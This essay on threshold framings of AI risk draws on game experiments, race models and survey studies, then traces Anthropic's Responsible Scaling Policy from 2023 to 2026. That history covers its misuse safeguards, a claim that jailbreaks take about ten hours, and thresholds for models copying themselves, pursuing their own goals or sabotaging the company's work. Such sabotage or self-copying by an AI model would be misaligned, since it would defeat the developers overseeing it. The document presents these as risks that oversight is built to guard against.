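The warning in that experiment made the threshold clearer without bringing it closer. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested a warning that did both. In it, 750 people played in groups of five, with 40 tokens each and the same ten rounds. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

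| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that paid at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

Players paid much more after the warning, but the warned groups were not significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start. This was partly because little time was left. Five players could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had paid 50 by halfway needed everyone to pay the maximum in every remaining round. AI developers face the same problem when a warning leaves them too little time to build a safeguard.

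The late warning still had some value, because the more precise version might have saved groups from a milder danger. All the groups that received it contributed at least 100 tokens, the amount they had originally expected to need, compared with 80% of groups that received no warning.

This experiment also suggests that knowing the threshold is not always enough for a group to reach it. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, half its money, but more than a third failed when the known threshold was 150, or three-quarters of the money. Hurlstone and colleagues believe they are the first to show this experimentally.

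Uncertainty about the threshold does not always destroy cooperation. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 paid about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to the range being narrower than in earlier games of this kind. The groups were also small, and players could see after every round who had paid, which may have helped.

### Unknown odds and slow starts

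In all these games, players knew that every number in the range was equally likely. Nobody can give comparable odds for the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, tested the effect of unknown odds with groups of six who had €40 each. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. For the rest, a student in another room, who did not know the purpose of the task, set the odds by spreading 52 balls over the 13 amounts.

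The groups paid an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they knew neither. The gap between €101 and €83 may be due to chance. Other experiments on unknown odds have produced mixed results, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

The study has clearer evidence on timing. When groups knew the threshold, those that paid little in the first round made up for it later, and all ten groups reached the target. When groups didn't know it, those that paid little at first usually continued to do so. Of the groups with unknown odds, the least generous paid €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the most generous paid €14 and €118. Forty per cent of the players facing unknown odds reported paying less than they had planned because others paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

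Waiting was therefore fairly safe when everyone knew how much they had to pay and by when. Otherwise, a slow start seems to have discouraged people from catching up. Dannenberg and colleagues think that early payments showed commitment in a way that free proposals could not. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and some groups may have had more generous members, who paid more in every round.

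### From players to AI companies and states

These experiments suggest that a threshold can help people act together if they know its location well enough and are able to stay on the safe side. AI companies have much less precise information than the successful groups had. A test that understates capability by half has a far larger error than the one that ended cooperation in the 140-to-160 game. Anthropic has also had to decide on safeguards when its tests neither showed nor ruled out a dangerous capability.

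The greater stakes in AI should offset some of this uncertainty, since people can keep cooperating under more uncertainty when the potential disaster is worse. But a company that cares only about profit will count only its own losses, which cannot exceed what it is worth, however many people a disaster would harm.

Everyone could locate a line such as Aguirre's cap on computation, but crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster. Players in the laboratory aimed for 150 chips because they would lose €15 if they fell short. Governments would have to create a similar penalty for crossing the cap. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for climate treaties and point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside the agreement.

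The small number of leading AI developers should make cooperation easier, because each can watch the others and see that its own choice matters, but inequality among them is likely to make it harder. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments with more than 1,600 people in groups of two and four. In the threshold games, groups earned less in total when some members had more money than others.

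Unequal players can disagree about what is fair. In one version, one player received 36 units a round and the other 12, and together they needed to pay 24. Splitting this equally would take all 12 of the poorer player's units, while paying in proportion to what each received would mean payments of 18 and 6. A leading AI company and a smaller rival could similarly disagree about whether both should pause for the same number of months.

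Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups of rich and poor players were much more likely to avoid disaster if they could exchange pledges. The rich players used the pledges to show that they would pay more, and the poor players trusted them.

The biggest difference from the laboratory games is the reward for moving first. A player who held back money saved a few euros, while an AI company that skips a safeguard might gain a whole market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which this reward cancels the deterrent effect of disaster. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, of which the leader gets 80 and the follower 20. Building it costs the leader 10, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. On average, the leader loses 38 and the follower loses 82, so leading is better by 44. If each side would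 lose 10,000 in a disaster, both average losses are far larger, but leading is still better by 44.

The model compares only leading with following, which carry the same risk, so the disaster cancels out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion with a model in which either of two rival states can reduce the risk by pausing. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level, but if both consider loss of control bad enough, each does better by pausing. In some intermediate cases, both would prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race, like players who know the threshold but don't trust each other to contribute. Aguirre, who supports such limits, is a co-author.

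In this model, states that are less sure they could win the race have more reason to pause, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players held back their money when they were unsure where the danger began. A vague forecast of when superintelligence will arrive could therefore make states less eager to race, even while uncertainty about the danger level weakens cooperation on safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances, and disaster is possible only when the more capable company is above it. If profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race and by 5% when both stay at the threshold, two equally advanced companies do better by both staying there once racing carries a constant risk of more than about 5% a year. Racing is the only stable outcome when the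 risk is low, and staying at the threshold is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can develop a model privately for months before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is, so their model leaves out uncertainty about the threshold, which was the most harmful factor in the laboratory games.

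## Survey experiments on how the public responds

In the laboratory games, players who faced a threshold also had more to lose, so the danger changed along with its description. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, came closer to changing the description alone. They showed 799 people the same warming trend, either as a line graph of winter temperatures or as a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the place more than people who saw the temperature graph did.

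That result concerns perception. Experimenters can also measure how worried people are, which policies they support and what they do, such as signing a petition. A survey of the public cannot show whether a government or company then adopts a safety measure. A description of AI could change what people notice without changing any of these other outcomes.

### A lake that froze or did not

As an undergraduate at Princeton, Grace Liu learned from residents and newspaper archives that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over a century. In the main experiment, participants read about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating. Each then saw one of two graphs, chosen at random, covering 1939 to 2019. The researchers generated the data so that both trends were equally strong, according to their own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*.

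Participants rated the effect of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for those who saw the lake graph and 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real records from five northern lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the temperature group had seen the temperatures.

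Across the experiments, the lake graph raised perceived impact by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would rate the impact higher than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of sudden change. Suppose a lake froze in eight winters of the 1940s, seven of the 1950s and one fewer in each later decade, until it froze only once in the 2010s. The decline is steady, but because the graph shows mostly frozen winters at one end and mostly unfrozen winters at the other, a viewer may see a point in between at which the lake stopped freezing.

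They tested this with computer modelling and with follow-up experiments on 398 people. Participants said whether they noticed a point where the pattern changed and which year had the biggest shift. According to SciCommBites, 73% of those shown the lake graph noticed such a point, compared with 56% of those shown the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who noticed a sudden change rated the impact of climate change higher.

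This supports the explanation, but the illusion probably doesn't account for the whole effect. The groups differed by only 17 percentage points in how many people noticed a sudden change, so noticing one would have to add more than five points on the ten-point scale to produce the gap between 6.6 and 7.5. People looking at the lake graph may also have seen a bigger change. The researchers consider it possible that the graph worked partly by reminding people of something they would miss or by being easier to read.

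"We are not hoodwinking people," Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, since both graphs represent the same warming. The data are equally accurate, but the graph that best conveyed the size of the change also led some viewers to believe in a sudden shift that had not happened.

For AI, one graph might show the length of the longest software task the best model can complete, and the other might show, for each year, whether it can complete a full day's work. All-or-nothing test scores, like the second graph, record only success or failure, which is one reason AI progress can look more abrupt than it is.

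However, a yes-or-no record doesn't reveal a trend until some of the answers change. If a lake has warmed by two degrees but still freezes every winter, the answer is "yes" every year. A yearly record of whether AGI existed would likewise have been almost all "no" throughout the early 2020s, even as test scores rose steeply. Because a safeguard can take a year or more to build, a single distant threshold may hide progress just when people need to notice it. With a series of smaller milestones, some answers would change early.

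### Putting a date on the arrival

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether a nearby threshold alarms people more than a distant one. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The AI in these forecasts could take over many kinds of skilled work, including programming, teaching and nursing. A fourth group read no forecast.

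Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that read none, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that their estimates of when automation would come changed only slightly.

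Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. If so, the urgency campaigners gain by naming an early date may be offset by a loss of credibility. But the experiment did not test credibility, and with three dates and several questions, one significant result could be due to chance.

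The null results are evidence only against large effects. If the four groups were of equal size, a comparison of two of them would detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations about 80% of the time. Such a comparison would therefore almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the lake graph's, but it could easily have missed a shift of three or four percentage points in support for a policy.

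Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) have since repeated a classic experiment on distance in time with 2,941 people and found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. This result weakens the reason to expect that a near date would make AI feel more concrete.

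Many people may also have expected AI to arrive soon anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that in a poll the following year, 49% of US adults expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Few expected a fast takeoff, in which expert-level AI leads quickly to superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

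Menon and Zhang's three forecasts all included a definite arrival date for transformative AI, so the experiment compared near thresholds with distant ones and did not test a forecast of gradual progress. They also ran the experiment two and a half years before the September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived, and people might respond differently now.

### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Warnings about superintelligence often describe AI passing some threshold, escaping control and killing everyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared such warnings with messages about more familiar harms. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

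Participants answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and participants chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

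This method ranks messages against one another. It had no control group that saw no message, so even the top-ranked message might not have moved anyone to act. Each theme's score is also based on only three messages, and one line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience and underestimate exponential growth. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Underestimating exponential growth is at least as much of a problem for the continuous framing. A capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but someone who hears only the doubling time may not expect that much growth.

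Some critics also worry that catastrophic messages distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

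In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline and a larger experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read.

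Neither study isolates the effect of describing a threshold, because both catastrophe and job loss could come suddenly or gradually. If messages about catastrophe fail to motivate people, that may be because extinction seems remote or unpleasant rather than because the messages describe a definite turning point.

### The missing comparison

Searches for an experiment that directly compares a threshold description of AI with a gradual one found none, though one may exist.

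Polls with varied wording are a poor substitute for experiments that vary how AI progress is described. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that asked 1,007 likely US voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The questions varied the policy and the alternative to it, but not whether AI progress was presented as gradual or as a threshold event.

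In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, while 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Only the first proposal includes a threshold, but the two also differ in what they would require. The first was also presented as an agree-or-disagree statement, and people tend to agree with statements in that format. The 11-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of framing.

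A proper test would give all participants the same evidence about AI capabilities, but tell half that AI is heading for superintelligence and the other half that it is becoming steadily more capable. Participants would then say which safety measures they want and when each should start. Asking about timing is essential because someone can strongly support a measure and still think it can wait. Reliably detecting a three-percentage-point difference in support would take about 4,400 people in each group, more than Menon and Zhang had in total.

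### Noticing a risk and supporting a policy

Descriptions of AI can change people's views on policy, at least briefly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64%.

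Menon and Zhang found no such effect, perhaps because their forecasts gave a date for the threat but included no politician's promise to deal with it. The questions also differed. It is easier to agree that politicians should do something than to back a particular policy. Battiston and colleagues found a less clear pattern for particular policies, and even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for redistribution.

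The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced ones made them about three points less willing. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Some may have dropped out because the link came at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not test whether any statement affected whether people signed. When they surveyed 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy views.

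The table separates the outcomes. A dash marks an outcome for which the researchers did not report an effect in their main results.

| What people saw | Perception | Worry | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake record instead of temperatures | Climate change seemed to have a larger impact | – | – | – |
| Forecast of when AI will take jobs | Expected dates moved little | Higher than with no forecast, but generally no higher for nearer dates | No change | – |
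| Headlines about existential risk | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe | – | – | – |
| Pessimistic political statement | No change in the perceived risk to one's own job | More people mentioned job losses | 6.7 points more support for intervention | No change in willingness to sign a petition |
| Messages on six themes | – | – | – | Jobs ranked first as a reason to act, existential risk last |

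A sharp threshold can therefore make a change more noticeable, even though an earlier predicted date for AI doesn't change people's views on policy. A graph of yes-or-no data helps people judge whether something has changed. To support a law, they also have to believe that it would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and they can learn little about either from the date when AI arrives.

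Public support for a safety measure can depend more on the alternative than on how the danger is described. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters favoured a ban on local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safety standards and other protections. This 19-point drop is nearly three times the effect of the pessimistic statement.

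General support for AI regulation is already high, so a new framing has limited room to raise it further. Fewer people treat AI as a priority. In a 2025 five-country survey cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Legislators can put off a popular measure if few voters will punish them for the delay, and companies that oppose it then have more influence. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

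Google search data suggest that a specific event may do more than a forecast to make AI a priority for the public. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after prominent scientists and executives warned of extinction in May 2023. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a volatile measure of public interest, and some people may have searched only to follow the news.

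## Anthropic's safeguards tied to capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has worked under threshold rules for longer than any other AI developer. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, switched on stronger safeguards under it in May 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a British AI governance research centre. Almost everything known about how the rules worked inside Anthropic comes from the company and its employees, who have an interest in defending the original policy and the decision to change it.

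### The 2023 policy

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. In the first version, a model would also trigger ASL-3 if it showed an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such distant models would need.

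Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

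The promise had an exception from the beginning. Williams and Freund cite a footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

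When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had hoped that staff would build safeguards faster if they treated them as a condition for launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could use to persuade competitors and governments to act. This hope mattered most for the highest levels, because the company doubted that it could protect its models against states on its own. It expected that by the time it had to, the danger would be clear and governments would help.

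### Changes before the first threshold

Anthropic changed the rules several times before ASL-3 took effect, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes in an appendix. In October 2024, version 2.0 removed self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3 because the company no longer thought the ability level it had originally chosen called for such strong safeguards. Reaching that level would only prompt more tests and faster preparation.

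The same version dropped a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous ones. Anthropic had found that it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. The formula for placing a trigger is meant to give the size of this buffer, so Anthropic, the developer with the most experience of such rules, could not supply the numbers the formula needs.

Version 2.0 also let six months of improvements to a trained model accumulate between full rounds of tests, up from three, because Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. A fourfold increase in effective computation, which counts better methods as extra computation, would still prompt a new round. In the earlier example, where capability doubles every four months, the extra three months mean the trigger has to be about 40% lower. Better tests could make up for the wait, but they would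 have to reveal 84% of a model's true capability instead of half.

In another, more important change in version 2.0, Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, the model would get the stronger safeguards, even if nobody could show that it was dangerous.

In March 2025, less than two months before it reached ASL-3, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It made the change in version 2.1, arguing that capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier pointed to this commitment when critics asked what would make the company stop after ASL-3.

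### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of novices using the model to make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, he adds, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and later led its rewrite.

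The date therefore depended on the burden of proof. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic would have had no duty to activate the safeguards in May 2025, or even by February 2026. Under the actual rule, people could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold without delaying the safeguards.

Preparation had started well before. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) keeps a plan from October 2024 that describes safeguards its teams were already building, seven months before they were needed. The plan had four layers against misuse:

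- checks on who gets access, with exemptions for trusted users such as safety testers
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
- a procedure for finding and quickly closing new jailbreaks, the tricks that users employ to get around a model's restrictions

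Much of the work was organisational. Karnofsky describes engineers fitting the classifiers into customer-facing systems, staff handling complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and negotiations with companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. He thinks the published standard gave them a common goal, and that Anthropic's systems would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy.

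This is the best available evidence that a threshold can focus attention usefully. Anthropic prepared before it reached the threshold and put real effort into doing so, which Karnofsky says it would not have done otherwise. But he is judging a policy he helped to invent, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without it. He is also unsure that this goal deserved so much effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the result was worth much. In a reply to Karnofsky's essay, he estimated that someone could jailbreak any leading model with about ten hours of work, a minor obstacle for anyone serious about building a biological weapon. He admitted that he had spent only about five hours on the question and might have missed unpublicized progress. If he is right, the threshold led to a great deal of work being done on time, but that work provided much less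 protection than the effort would suggest.

The results of ASL-3's security half were less clear. Its best-known measure limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would take longer to copy a model's very large weights. Karnofsky credits the policy with bringing in more security staff and effort, but worries that the focus on a few prominent measures drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

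Staff also disagreed about the target. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 exempted all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from many users sharing a jailbreak, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement only shortly before activating the standard.

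### A grey zone that more evidence did not clear

By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. This put them in the grey zone Karnofsky had warned about, where the results are neither reassuring nor proof of danger. Written tests don't measure whether a person following a protocol will spill a sample, misread a result or fail to notice that a culture has died.

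Anthropic therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people did practical laboratory work. It described the results as ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If capability doubled every four months, the newest models at the end of a nine-month study would be almost five times as capable as the one studied.

The delay matters more when a trial's results are reassuring than when they are alarming. If a trial found that an old model gave novices substantial help, people would reasonably expect a stronger model to help at least as much, but a finding of little help would apply only to the old model. A developer that keeps releasing better models could therefore run one careful trial after another without ever being able to show that its latest model gives novices little help.

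OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached similar positions within about three months of Anthropic. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and applied extra safeguards as a precaution. Its framework included a buffer, so the company could act on a warning without declaring that the model had crossed the main threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic instead each applied the full category to a doubtful case. These companies watch one another closely, and blocking requests was easier to accept once a competitor had done so, so the three decisions are not independent evidence.

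Anthropic could adopt safeguards while unsure whether its models had crossed a capability threshold, but this uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments to act. Anthropic concluded that it made "a weak external case" for action by others. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic claims some credit for these laws. Karnofsky does not think that governments have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

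He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could both prevent harm and convince a sceptical government. A threshold must come early to prevent harm, while the evidence is still weak, but convincing such a government takes strong evidence, which comes later. Anthropic's first activation came roughly early enough to prevent harm, so the evidence was too weak to convince a sceptical government.

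### Near and distant thresholds

ASL-3 was close and achievable, and Karnofsky says preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of those for ASL-3. People generally understood the next levels to require protecting a model from theft by state-backed hackers once it could greatly accelerate AI research or help a moderately resourced state programme build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

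Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a five-kilometre race, where runners finish faster if they aim for a personal record than if they aim for the world record.

Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should pause to meet the requirement. He expected most observers to dismiss a pause by one company as a false alarm while the evidence remained ambiguous. Some competitors would see it as an opportunity, so he doubted the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would gain from joint restraint.

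The heavy burden of crossing a threshold also affected how Anthropic assessed risk. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he was part of the organisation, and outsiders could not see the discussions.

The AI R&D-4 threshold in version 2.2 shows how this pressure could matter. It applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would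 like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a higher threshold.

Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, so the timing doesn't show that the company changed the rule for the sake of one model. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered much of what the threshold would have required. Still, the company handled two similar doubts differently. It applied the safeguards in full when it could not rule out that a model had reached the biological threshold. When it could barely rule out the research threshold, it judged that the model was below it, published the sabotage report as a partial substitute and then removed the threshold.

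### Version 3.0 and its later changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements are now in the second category.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
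| Helping capable groups make new types of such weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, which probably requires security against states |
| Sabotaging an organisation that relies heavily on AI | Publish the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
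| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, and assess the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself |

Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

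Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor about to develop such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless or secretive. Critics want a pause most in that kind of race, but Karnofsky expects it to be least useful there. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarifies that the company may pause in other circumstances, but does not require it to.

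Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with a high level of future protection and could lower it if others did less. It now begins lower and will add more if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The change does not affect the ASL-3 protections already in place.

To keep safety work moving without the threat of a pause, version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress and tries not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it. Many have target dates, so work on them starts without anyone having to agree on how a threshold is defined or whether a model has crossed it. However, the schedule will not speed up by itself if capabilities improve faster than expected.

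Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals. By April 2026, it had launched several ambitious security research projects, an easy goal that it then replaced with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed a harder goal in October 2026, about three months early. It had promised a method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and judged for itself that it had met the goal it set.

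Another goal from that month was a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. A threshold for each model does not limit how quickly the next one arrives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks rules against deploying dangerous models may need an addition that addresses the speed of research.

The other main addition is the Risk Report. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the danger from its public models and some that it uses only internally, explain the safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify the risk. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because competitors would anyway, it must explain its comparison with them and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's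 public mission, must then approve the report.

A Risk Report can give a graded answer instead of the yes or no that a threshold requires. For instance, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats harm from some known kinds of misalignment as "likely to be mitigated" and warns that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Karnofsky expects such reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because admitting a danger no longer commits Anthropic to a ruinous response. Without that commitment, however, a report of serious danger has no automatic consequences.

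Anthropic still uses thresholds, but it has had to keep redefining the one for automated research. In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. It was unclear whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified AI progress. The two can differ widely, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

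Version 3.4, from July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, the second test requires roughly 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much.

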